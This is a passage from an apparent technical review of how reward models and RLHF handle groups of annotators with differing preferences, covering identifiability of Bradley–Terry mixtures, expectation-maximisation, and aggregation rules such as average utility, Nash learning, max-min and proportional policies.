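Noisy choices leave a similar ambiguity. Suppose that in a divided population, 60% of people give A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and 40% give them −2, 0 and 2. In a mostly indifferent population, 20% give rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and everyone else values the three responses equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both populations choose A over B 57.6% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 59.6% of the time. They match because the choices of the 40% who prefer C offset those of an equal number who prefer A, giving the same even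 split as random choices. A model that always writes A would give 40% of the divided population the response they like least, while nobody in the mostly indifferent population would prefer another response.

### Two Bradley–Terry groups

Restricting the number of groups makes the groups and their weights easier to recover. If two Bradley–Terry groups judge n responses, each group has n − 1 unknown reward gaps and a single unknown weight sets the mix, which makes 2n − 1 unknowns. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of responses supplies one equation.

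| Responses | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 |

With three or four responses there are too few equations, so many different mixtures will usually fit. Five is the smallest number of responses at which the equations outnumber the unknowns, but the equations are nonlinear and could still have several solutions.

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on mixtures of ranking models, proved that with five or more responses there is almost always only one solution, apart from swapping the names of the two groups. They rewrote the equations as polynomials and used algebra software to count the solutions for one set of rewards and weights. They then used a theorem from algebraic geometry to extend the count to nearly all other sets. For six or more responses, they added one response at a time and showed that its two rewards normally follow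 from the solution already found.

"Almost always" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a population drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have no chance of being one. Zhang and colleagues repeat an example of an exception from earlier work, with two equal groups and any number of responses. In one version, one group gives the first two responses rewards of 2 and 2, and the other group gives them −2 and −2. In the other version, the rewards are 2 and −2 for one group and −2 and 2 for the other. Everyone gives all remaining responses a reward of 0. In both versions, people split evenly on every pair of responses, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the people who like the first response also like the second.

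Zhang and colleagues consider such cases pathological and think analysts can reasonably assume they don't occur. I would not assume this for preference data, because one of the main reasons to fit a mixture is to find groups with opposing preferences. The divided population above is also an exception, no matter how many responses the annotators compare, because its groups have exactly opposite rewards.

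Populations close to an exception are identifiable in principle, but telling them apart takes many comparisons. If the weights in the example with two equal groups change to 0.51 and 0.49, the two versions no longer give identical data, but their choice probabilities differ by at most 0.015 on any pair. Twice the standard error shrinks to that size only after about 4,300 comparisons of a single pair.

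The theorem also assumes that annotators have compared all ten pairs among five responses to the same prompt. HH-RLHF has one pair per prompt, which gives one equation for three unknowns. A mixture of reward models can still produce a definite answer on such data, because the models compute rewards from features that many prompts share. That answer depends on the assumption that each group values those features the same way for every prompt.

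Zhang and colleagues leave open the case of more than two groups. By the same count, three groups need at least seven responses and five groups need at least eleven.

### Limits on how many people share a favourite

Even when p* does not determine the groups, it restricts them. Kim and colleagues group people by their favourite response and prove that the share whose favourite is y cannot exceed y's lowest win probability against any rival. This holds because everyone whose favourite is y prefers it to every rival, and so counts towards each of y's win probabilities.

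In their example with majorities of 2/3, the lowest win probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C. At most a third of people can have B as their favourite, and at most a third can have C, so A must be the favourite of at least a third. Both populations in the example satisfy these limits.

The limits become looser as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues tested them on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and found an average upper limit of 0.189. They call this meaningfully tight, but it is nearly four times the average share of people who rank a given film first, which must be 1/20, or 0.05.

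The proof assumes that people never choose against their own ranking. If noise sometimes makes them do so, the limit can fail. For example, suppose everyone gives y a reward one point higher than each rival. Then y is everyone's favourite, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins only 73% of its comparisons, so the limit would wrongly imply that at least 27% of people have another favourite.

### Several answers from one person

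Comparisons are linked if the developer knows that the same person made them. For this, the developer needs only a random identifier for each annotator, not a name or demographic information.

Suppose a person judges two pairs, and let p_u and s_u be the probabilities that a member of group u picks the first response in each. If a person's choices are independent once their group is fixed, the probability of picking the first response both times is

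Σ η(u) p_u s_u = p* s* + the covariance of p_u and s_u across people.

Anonymous feedback gives p* and s*, and linked feedback also gives the covariance between p_u on one pair and p_u on another. If the two pairs are the same, this covariance is the variance of p_u, which is zero only when p_u is the same for all groups on that pair. Shirali and colleagues likewise show that two or more comparisons from one person reveal the spread of preferences. The table shows this for the divided population and the mostly indifferent one.

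| Probability | Divided | Mostly indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| B beats C | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| A beats C | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| The same person prefers A to B and B to C | 0.471 | 0.355 |
| The same person answers A–B the same way twice | 0.790 | 0.558 |
| A person offered all three picks B | 0.117 | 0.290 |

Two answers from the same annotator are enough to distinguish these populations, but recovering several groups in full may take more. Zhang and colleagues describe an established technique for mixtures of rankings that needs at least three comparisons from the same type of user. A typical annotator in PRISM or Community Alignment made far more than three, but HH-RLHF has no annotator identities, so its comparisons cannot be grouped by annotator.

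### Choosing from two responses or three

The last row of the table shows another way to separate the populations. People who are strongly for or against A rarely pick the middle response, while indifferent people pick it a third of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) argues from results of this kind that binary comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences, and that developers should ask people to choose among three responses.

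They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, where the weights β vary from person to person, and ask whether the data determine the distribution of β. They prove that single binary comparisons do not determine it. If half of the population has weights β and half has −β, the population splits evenly on every pair, whatever β is.

That counterexample is one of the special cases that Zhang and colleagues exclude, but the problem is more general when the number of groups is unlimited. Any two opposed groups of equal size can be replaced by another such pair without changing p*. The logistic function's expansion around zero shows what is missing:

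σ(z) = ½ + z/4 − z³/48 + …

Apart from the constant, the formula contains only odd powers of the reward gap z. Binary comparisons averaged over people therefore give information about the means of z and z³, but not directly about the mean of z², which is needed for the variance. The corresponding formula for a choice among three responses does contain squares.

For three-way choices, Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from a 2012 economics paper by Fox and others. It says that one choice from each of infinitely many people determines the distribution of β under these conditions:

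- The distribution does not have extremely heavy tails.
- The features vary continuously over a region that includes zero.
- People's preferences are independent of the responses they see.
- Each choice offers at least three responses.

Real feedback may violate the independence condition. PRISM participants chose their own topics, so people with different preferences probably saw different responses. Continuous variation is also an idealisation for text. The theorem further relies on Bradley–Terry noise and on rewards that are linear in known features.

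The case against binary comparisons is weaker than the paper suggests, because the paper proves it only for one comparison per person. The abstract extends the claim to any finite amount of data per user, but the counterexample fails with two comparisons linked to the same person. Under the theorem's other conditions, two such comparisons determine the whole distribution. Each logistic function of a person's reward gap supplies the odd powers, and the product of two supplies the even powers that a single function lacks.

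Chidambaram and colleagues consider people who make many binary comparisons, but they require enough comparisons to work out each person's β separately, which could take thousands. Recovering the distribution across a population requires far fewer comparisons from each person. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when there are only two groups, three-way choices reduce the number of responses needed from five to four.

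Chidambaram and colleagues illustrate the theory with an experiment on simulated users. They created three personalities, two of which were exact opposites and had 30% of users each, and asked each user to choose once between short phrases that describe a personality. The table shows, for each personality, how often the best of the resulting models predicted its choices.

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
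|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| Recovered groups, two-way choices | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| Recovered groups, three-way choices | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| True groups known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

With two-way choices, accuracy for the two opposed personalities stays close to chance, as the theory predicts. Three-way choices improve accuracy for both, but it remains far below what is achievable with the true groups, and accuracy for the third personality falls slightly. Part of the improvement may come from having more data, since each three-way choice compares the winner with two rivals instead of one.

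### Expectation-maximisation

When feedback is linked, the usual way to look for groups is expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with unrecorded categories. It alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and estimating what each group prefers:

1. Choose a number of groups, and guess a reward function and a weight for each.
2. For each annotator and group, multiply together the probabilities that the group's reward function gives to the annotator's recorded choices, then multiply the result by the group's weight. Divide by the total over all groups to get the probability that the annotator belongs to this group.
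3. Set each group's new weight to the average of these probabilities over all annotators.
4. Refit each group's reward function, counting each annotator's comparisons in proportion to the probability that the annotator belongs to the group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

Suppose group A has weight 0.8 and chooses the short answer in any pair with probability 0.9, while group B has weight 0.2 and chooses it with probability 0.1. One annotator picks the short answer once and the detailed answer twice. Step 2 gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0072 for A and 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162 for B. The annotator therefore belongs to B with probability 0.0162/0.0234, or 69%, so 69% of the weight of their comparisons goes to B's reward function and 31% to A's.

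This version is called soft assignment. Chidambaram and colleagues use it in EM-DPO, which trains one language model per group by direct preference optimisation. Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment, which places each annotator entirely in the group whose reward function best explains their choices, so the annotator in the example would count as a full member of B.

Hard assignment is simpler, but it puts some annotators in the wrong group because their choices are noisy. If every annotator in the example made only one comparison, everyone who chose the detailed answer would go into B. B's estimated weight would be 0.26 instead of 0.20, and both groups would look unanimous. With three comparisons each, the estimate falls to about 0.22, and with many more the two kinds of assignment give nearly the same result.

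In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation, hard assignment placed every user in the correct group after four iterations. This was an easy case because each simulated user applied one fixed standard to every prompt. Suppose instead that two groups choose the first response with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 on every pair. With 19 comparisons each, the median in PRISM, about 3% of annotators would look more like the other group. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a third would.

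The weights from step 3 estimate each group's share of the annotators, whereas the feedback weight η(u) is the group's share of the comparisons. These shares differ if members of one group make more comparisons on average than members of another. To estimate η(u), the developer has to weight each annotator's membership probabilities by the number of comparisons that annotator made.

### Starting points and the number of groups

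EM improves its initial guess step by step, so it can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to its starting point. The algorithm printed in their paper begins with identical copies of one language model and equal weights. From that start, every annotator would belong equally to every group, so all copies would receive the same update and remain identical. In practice, Chidambaram and colleagues start from a rough grouping made by K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

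A better starting point for EM cannot help if the data do not identify the groups. Suppose each annotator judges a single pair once and 74% choose the short answer. Two groups with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that choose it with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would produce this rate, but so would two equal groups with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50. EM with soft assignment leaves either solution unchanged. Running EM from several starting points is therefore a useful check. If the runs fit the data equally well but find different groups, the groups reflect the starting points.

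The developer also has to choose the number of groups. An extra group never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so the choice should depend on how well the model predicts comparisons left out of training. Even this test may not settle the number. Shen and colleagues found that MiCRo's performance was relatively stable as they added groups, which is reassuring for prediction but does little to show how many groups exist. Chidambaram and colleagues report four latent groups for their simulation with three personalities.

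A small group is easy to miss in anonymous feedback. Suppose 98% of annotators choose a short answer over a detailed one with probability 0.9, and the other 2% do so with probability 0.1. Overall, annotators choose the short answer 88.4% of the time, a rate that a single group could also produce. The small group is much easier to find if each annotator's answers are linked. Among 1,500 annotators with 19 comparisons each, nearly all of the group's 30 members would choose the detailed answer at least ten times, while the chance that even one of the other 1,470 annotators would do so is about half a percent. However, those 30 people supply only 570 comparisons for learning their reward function, and a small group that disagrees with the majority on only a few topics would be much harder to find.

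Chidambaram and colleagues ran a more realistic test of EM-DPO on polling data, simulating 1,500 users from four countries' survey answers, with 32 questions per user. Averaged over the countries, accuracy was 73.5% with recovered groups, 73.0% with one model for everyone and 74.0% with the true countries known. At least by this measure, the countries' answers evidently differed too little for the experiment to show how well EM recovers groups.

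### Methods that do without annotator identities

MiCRo is a method for finding groups in anonymous comparisons. Shen and colleagues keep an existing reward model fixed and train several small scoring layers, or heads, on top of it. Another small network, the router, takes the prompt as input and assigns each head a weight. Training maximises the probability that the weighted mixture gives to the recorded choices.

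The training loss also contains a term that pushes the weights towards equality, to prevent one head from dominating. This makes the weights unreliable estimates of η(u). If the two heads' preferences on one pair were fixed at 0.9 and 0.1 and the aggregate was 0.74, the term, at the strength Shen and colleagues used, would lower the first head's weight from 0.80 to about 0.67.

In a second stage, the router learns from 50 examples for each criterion of judgement, and each prompt now includes a description of what the user wants. For each example, the method raises the weights of heads that predicted the choice well. At one setting of the method's temperature parameter, this update matches step 2 of EM applied to a single comparison.

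The table gives average accuracy over the criteria in two test sets, HelpSteer2 and RPR.

| Training data | Test data | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 0.659 | 0.784 | 0.822 |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| preference-700K | RPR | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.811 |

MiCRo does best in every row, but its lead over a single reward model ranges from 1 to 16 points. The largest lead comes from a small training set from which the researchers removed every pair on which all criteria agreed. The smallest comes from preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary comparisons. The evidence for prompt-dependent weights is also less certain than it looks. The paper reports identical accuracies on all nine RPR criteria for fixed-weight mixtures trained on two different datasets, so at least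 one set of figures is probably a copying error.

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used to detect hidden context in HH-RLHF, estimates how much the utility of each response varies but does not identify who holds which view. It would give the same result for the divided and mostly indifferent populations, because their anonymous comparisons are identical. A developer can use it to flag responses that may be contentious, then use linked answers to check whether people really disagree about them.

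Another approach is to look for any set of reward functions in which, on every pair of responses, the share that favours a response equals the share of annotators who chose it. Halpern and colleagues call this pairwise calibration, and Kim and colleagues relate their own method to it. In the earlier example, where every pair splits evenly, one reward function for ABC and one for CBA form a perfectly calibrated set, and so do one for BAC and one for CAB. Calibration therefore preserves the size of each disagreement, but the reward functions need not correspond to any real group of people.

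## Whether the mixture is the right target

Most of the methods described so far try to reproduce the aggregate preference p*, whether or not they look for the groups behind it. The main argument for this is that each comparison counts as one vote, however strongly the annotator felt, so nobody has to judge whether one person's annoyance outweighs another's delight. A group also can't move p* by more than its feedback weight. Finally, p* is observable, because if a developer asks 1,000 more people about a pair, the share who choose y₁ estimates p* with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

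Even with a table of vote shares, someone must still decide what a language model should write. Standard training ranks responses by Borda count, and if the drift penalty is weak, the trained model writes the top-ranked one almost every time. Some critics think votes are the wrong information to collect, while others accept the votes but want a different rule for choosing responses from them.

### Average utility

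In the college-advice example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, only the 20% of users from low-income families want information about the Pell Grant, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. That saves most users a few lines of reading, but poorer students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college. Suppose mentioning the grant has a utility of 10 for each low-income user and −1 for everyone else. The average utility is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so by this measure the chatbot should mention it.

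Aouad and colleagues analyse a case with Bradley–Terry noise in which choosing y₁ over y₂ benefits 70% of people by 1 and harms the other 30% by a larger amount. The table shows what happens as that harm grows.

| Cost to the 30% | Aggregate preference for y₁ | Average utility of y₁ minus that of y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.592 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.526 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.512 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 0.512 | −29.3 |

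With a cost of 3, the majority contributes 0.7 × σ(1) = 0.512 to the aggregate and the minority contributes 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.014. A larger cost can remove only that last 0.014. The logistic function has already flattened the minority's strong preference before the mixture averages anything, and y₁ wins however much the minority loses. (The paper states a range of majority shares that is empty when the cost is 3, but its derivation allows any share up to 75%, so the example stands.)

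The usual philosophical support for average utility is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Aouad and colleagues cite. It assumes that both individuals' and society's preferences between gambles follow the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats people alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society must then rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities.

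### Why anonymous comparisons do not reveal it

The population in which 30% lose 3 chooses y₁ 52.6% of the time, and so does a population in which everybody has the same reward gap of 0.104 in favour of y₁. The average gap is −0.2 in the first population and 0.104 in the second, so y₂ has the higher average utility in the first and y₁ in the second. Even an unlimited number of anonymous comparisons would look the same for both populations.

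Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this kind for people who choose without noise. In that setting, multiplying one group's utilities by a hundred changes none of its choices, so the data contain no information about how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any preference model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards, and gave three proofs.

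The first proof keeps the average reward gap fixed while concentrating it in a smaller and smaller share of the population. If everyone has a reward gap of 1 in favour of y₁, they choose y₁ 73% of the time. If 1% of people have a gap of 100 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but the population chooses y₁ only 50.5% of the time. Shrinking that 1% further, and raising its gap to match, brings the choices arbitrarily close to coin flips. No algorithm can therefore guarantee the right ranking after a number of comparisons that depends only on the average rewards.

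The second proof uses Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory. Roughly, if a rule ranks three or more options by comparing each pair separately and respects unanimity, it must either produce inconsistent rankings for some electorates or always follow one voter. A later version shows that a rule whose rankings are nearly always consistent must nearly always follow one voter. An algorithm that recovered the average-utility ranking could run on each pair separately and would give consistent rankings without following one voter.

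The third proof constructs populations that produce identical preference data but have different average rewards. Two equal groups prefer a response y₀ to every other response with probabilities 2/3 + τ and 2/3 − τ. The aggregate probability is 2/3 for any τ, but y₀'s lead in average reward grows from 0.69 when τ is 0 to 1.41 when τ is 0.3. The proof then mixes many such populations, with each response serving as y₀ in some of them, and uses a larger τ for one response than for the others. That response has the highest average reward, but in the mixture every pair of responses is split 50–50.

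Developers can avoid the impossibility by recording who answered. Shirali and colleagues show that if one person of each type judges every pair, the unanimous verdicts are enough to tell which response has the higher average utility. The probability of a unanimous verdict is the product of the individual probabilities, so the ratio of the probability that everyone picks y₁ to the probability that everyone picks y₂ is e raised to the sum of the reward gaps. For a panel of ten that matches the example, with seven gaps of 1 and three of −3, the sum is −2. Unanimous panels therefore favour y₂ by 7.4 to 1, in line with average utility.

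Only about one such panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. The paper proves that, with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind applied directly to the language model must discard every pair on which the panel disagrees. In a test with three simulated annotator types that preferred long, short and medium-length texts, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers obtained those labels by resampling the simulated annotators until they agreed, which nobody could do with people. It is more practical to fit a separate reward model to each type and average the results.

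### Worst-case losses and Nash learning

Since no method can always find the response with the highest average utility, Gölz and colleagues ask how much a method can lose. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses y₁ with probability σ(κ × the utility gap). A large κ means that choices follow utilities closely. With κ = 5, for example, a person picks the best possible response over the worst 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. (A policy is a set of probabilities with which the model writes each response.)

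Some distortion is unavoidable. Let κ = 10, and suppose 4.8% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The remaining 95.2% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every pair then splits evenly. In pairs that include a, the few people who almost always choose it offset the many who choose it slightly less than half the time, and in all other pairs, each person values both responses equally. Response a has an average utility of 0.048 and the others have 0.0095, a fivefold difference, but nothing in anonymous data distinguishes a from the rest, so when there are many responses, a method can do little better than guess which is best on average.

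The general form of this limit is F = (κ/2)(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)), which is close to κ/2 unless κ is small.

| Method | Distortion | Value at κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least F | At least 5 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | F | 5 |
| Standard training, no limit on drift | At most F²; at least about κ when κ is large | At most 25 |
| Standard training, limited drift | Can grow exponentially with κ | – |

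Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy. The first player's score is the probability that annotators would prefer a response from its policy to one from the opponent's. The method trains the model towards an equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against every permitted opponent. If two-thirds of annotators prefer response A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time, whereas standard training gives all three the same reward and leaves the model unchanged.

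The proof of the bound for Nash learning is short. It first traps the curved logistic function between straight lines, which gives, for any policies π and π′,

win rate of π over π′ − ½ ≤ κ[L × average utility of π − ℓ × average utility of π′],

where L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ is its average slope from 0 to κ. Let π be the equilibrium and π′ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium's win rate is at least ½, so the right-hand side cannot be negative, and the second average utility is at most L/ℓ = F times the first. The argument works for any drift limit because the equilibrium has to hold its own against every policy within the limit.

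A guarantee of this kind still permits the error in the 70–30 example. Without a penalty, Nash learning always outputs y₁ because y₁ has a 52.6% majority. On a scale from 0 to 1 with κ = 3, the average utility is 0.23 for y₁ and 0.30 for y₂. The ratio is 1.3, which is within the theorem's limit of 1.66.

The size of the distortion also depends on the zero point of the utility scale. If everyone in the fivefold example valued every response 0.5 more, no choice would change, but the ratio would fall from 5 to 1.07. The bounds also don't describe typical cases. The exponential result for standard training applies only when annotators compare responses very different from those the model tends to write, as in the earlier construction with one popular response. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the compared responses match the model's own. On the Pew survey questions,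 Borda count and average reward mostly gave the same ranking.

The same mathematics applies to leaderboards such as Arena, which fit a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes on pairs of chatbots. When drift is not limited, the distortion of standard training stays below F² only if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues note that Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, and that distortion has no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs.

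### The sign estimator

Another way to address the impossibility is to assume, as Aouad and colleagues do, that individual utilities are symmetric around the average. For every person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority then prefers whichever response in a pair has the higher average utility. Let t be the first response's average utility minus the second's. If t is zero, each person's deviation is matched by an opposite one, so the vote splits evenly. Raising t makes everyone more likely to choose the first response, so its vote share is above one half exactly when t is positive.

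The sign estimator fits the reward model to majority preferences. It counts how often people chose the response with the higher reward and ignores the size of the reward gap. Cross-entropy also fits the vote shares, so when no single reward function can match them all, the fitted model may get the direction of some majorities wrong.

The assumption is stronger than it first appears, because the proof needs the gaps between responses to be symmetric, not just the utilities of each response. Suppose three equal groups value one response at −1, 0 and 1 and another at 0, 1 and −1. Each response's utilities are symmetric around zero. Two groups prefer the second response by 1 and the third prefers the first by 2, so the second gets 53% of the vote even though the averages are equal. The 70–30 example also fails this condition, and there the sign estimator picks y₁, just as standard training does.

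In the simulation with 200 artificial personas, the reward fitted by standard training ranked 11.6% of pairs differently from the average reward, compared with 8.2% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between the fitted and average reward vectors from 63 to 42 degrees. When the researchers increased the variance of the personas' preferences twelvefold, the disagreement rates were 18.2% and 11.2%. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the sign estimator tolerates some departure from it. It also did better than expectation-maximisation with two, three or five groups, although expectation-maximisation was given information about which comparisons came from the same persona.

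According to a summary of a later version, for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, the estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method on real human feedback. Aouad and colleagues can use such data to test predictions of people's choices but not estimates of average utility, because no one knows the true average.

The method has practical drawbacks. The count of correct predictions changes in jumps, so training has to use a smooth approximation that becomes steeper over time. In the theoretical analysis, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators. Multiplying all the fitted rewards by ten leaves every prediction the same, so the rewards have no natural scale and the developer has to set the drift penalty by trial and error.

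### Comparing strength of feeling

Averaging utilities assumes that a gap of 3 for one person means three times as much as a gap of 1 for another. Pairwise comparisons cannot test this assumption, because a large reward gap may reflect consistent choices instead of strong feelings. If the 30% in the example choose more consistently but really lose only 1 from y₁, the average utility of y₁ is 0.4 higher than that of y₂ instead of 0.2 lower.

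Harsanyi's theorem does not solve the problem. It uses utilities derived from choices between gambles, such as choosing between a guaranteed mediocre answer and an even chance of a good or a bad one. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities concern definite outcomes instead. Even when utilities are derived from gambles, each person's scale is arbitrary, and treating people alike requires a common scale.

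Average utility can also give a small group too much power. If 1% of people have a utility gap of 200 in favour of a response and 99% have a gap of 2 against it, the average favours the response by 0.02. Siththaranjan and colleagues present the college-advice example as a failure of standard training, but they also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous".

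Defenders of average utility can reply that ignoring strength of feeling is also a judgement. Counting votes gives one student's chance of paying for college the same importance as another's wish to skip a paragraph, which hardly anyone would defend. This reply is convincing when facts outside the comparisons show what is at stake, as they do for the grant. It gives less support to averaging fitted rewards across thousands of ordinary prompts, where the only evidence of how strongly people feel is how consistently they choose. Shirali and colleagues, who favour the average, accept that people may sometimes not have reward functions at all. Developers would then have to define their aims in terms of choice probabilities, as p* does.

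### The worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose judging a model by the group it serves worst. Their max-min objective is to find the policy π that maximises

min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u is group u's reward function. The algorithm first finds the groups by expectation-maximisation and fits a reward model to each. At every round of reinforcement learning, it then works out which group has the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. The feedback weights do not appear in the objective, so over-recruiting one group no longer tilts the result.

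The table adds max-min training to the earlier comparison with the original Tulu2-7B. It gives percentage win rates by the standards of the first and second group in each pair. The second group was the minority in the 10:1 data.

| Pair of groups | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
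| 3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min training did best for the second group in every pair, beating the 10:1 models by 10 to 15 points. Its training data came from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 models. Against those, the second group's gain averages about 4 points, less than the standard error of 7 for a single figure. All six differences favour max-min, which is encouraging, but GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the answers.

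Max-min training removes the mixture weights from the objective, but it still needs data from each group. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that it fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons, so the estimate is poorest for a small minority, which is often the group the method is meant to protect. Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's comparisons to train a shared layer that extracts features of a response, and each group has only a small set of its own parameters.

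| Minority share | Film reviews: max-min | Film reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: max-min | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The figures are the minority's average scores. A max-min model trained on the true rewards reached 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on mathematics, where the minority mainly wanted answers that use guiding questions. Sharing helps most when the minority is tiny, as expected. On mathematics, max-min is ahead once the minority reaches 15%. Its mathematics score is lower at 5% than at 1%, so the runs probably vary a lot. The film-review test also suits a shared layer, because both simulated groups valued concise reviews.

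Siththaranjan and colleagues used their distributional models to test a cautious rule that doesn't require dividing people into groups. The rule scores each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated utilities. With one version of the model, it reduced the share of jailbreak prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher from 32% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%. The rule avoids responses that provoke disagreement, but it doesn't identify who disagrees.

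A more basic objection to max-min is that one very small group can control the outcome. If a developer puts three people with unusual tastes in their own group, and that group is the worst off, max-min training has to prioritize it.

### Which combinations of rewards are well defined

Max-min also depends on the absolute level of each group's rewards, which comparisons cannot determine. Suppose group A gives y₁ a reward of 2 and y₂ a reward of 0, group B gives them 0 and 1, and there is no drift penalty. If the model writes y₁ with probability π, A's average reward is 2π and B's is 1 − π. The smaller of the two is highest when they are equal, at π = 1/3. Adding 1 to both of A's rewards doesn't change A's choices, which depend only on the difference between rewards. But B is now the worst-off group whenever π is above zero, so the best policy under max-min is never to write y₁.

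Shirali and colleagues turn this into a general argument. They consider rules that combine the groups' rewards for a response into one number. According to their Proposition 3.1, such a rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, if it ranks responses in the same order for every set of rewards that fits the preferences. That excludes max-min, and they take the plain average as the natural choice among the remaining rules.

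The proposition is not quite right as stated. The cube of the summed rewards is not affine, but it ranks responses in the same order as the sum, whatever constants one adds to each group's rewards. The proof assumes that adding these constants preserves the differences between combined rewards, while the statement requires only that it preserve their order. The stronger assumption is reasonable for training with a drift penalty, since the size of the differences affects what the model writes. If only the order is preserved and the rule is continuous, the conclusion would be that the rule ranks responses by some weighted sum.

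Each group's zero point cannot be determined from comparisons, but a developer can choose one. For instance, each group's reward could be measured as its gain over the model from step one, or as its shortfall from the best model for that group. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes neither measure, so a max-min rule based on either is well defined. Proposition 3.1 does not exclude such rules, because it covers only rules that use one response's rewards at a time, and these measures also depend on other responses. Mukherjee and colleagues instead argue that assuming rewards are linear in known features makes comparisons between groups meaningful. But that assumption fixes the zero point only by convention, because adding a fixed vector to every response's features would change the groups' reward levels by different amounts without affecting any choice.

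The argument would also exclude the average if the scale of each group's rewards were unknown. Shirali and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all groups choose with the same amount of noise. Without that assumption, one could double a single group's rewards and still fit its choices. The only weighted sums whose rankings would never change are those that put all their weight on one group. So the proposition is a reason to prefer average utility to max-min only for someone who already accepts that strengths of preference can be compared across groups.

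### Proportional policies

Kim and colleagues object more to how training uses people's votes than to the votes themselves. Suppose 51% of people prefer y₁. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. Let β be the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response, the trained model writes y₁ 60% of the time with β = 0.1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.01. Without this penalty, models trained with either the standard method or Nash learning always write y₁.

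A proportional policy would produce y₁ about 51% of the time. Kim and colleagues require each response's probability to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. The ideal case is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and returns that person's favourite response. A group with 30% of the population then gets its favourite 30% of the time instead of never, and a small error in the weights has only a small effect.

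A proportional model satisfies fewer users than one that always follows the majority. If 70% always prefer y₁ and 30% always prefer y₂, a model that always writes y₁ satisfies 70% of users, while a proportional model satisfies 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. With a 51 to 49 split, the figures are 51% and 50%, so proportionality barely reduces satisfaction when the majority's claim is weakest. Proportionality is harder to defend when the minority prefers a false or dangerous answer. If 5% of users prefer such an answer, the model would give it to everyone 5% of the time and do harm at that rate.

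Random dictatorship also never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice. If half the population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst and the other half ranks them C, B, A, it never selects B, although B is nobody's last choice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition uses only first choices.

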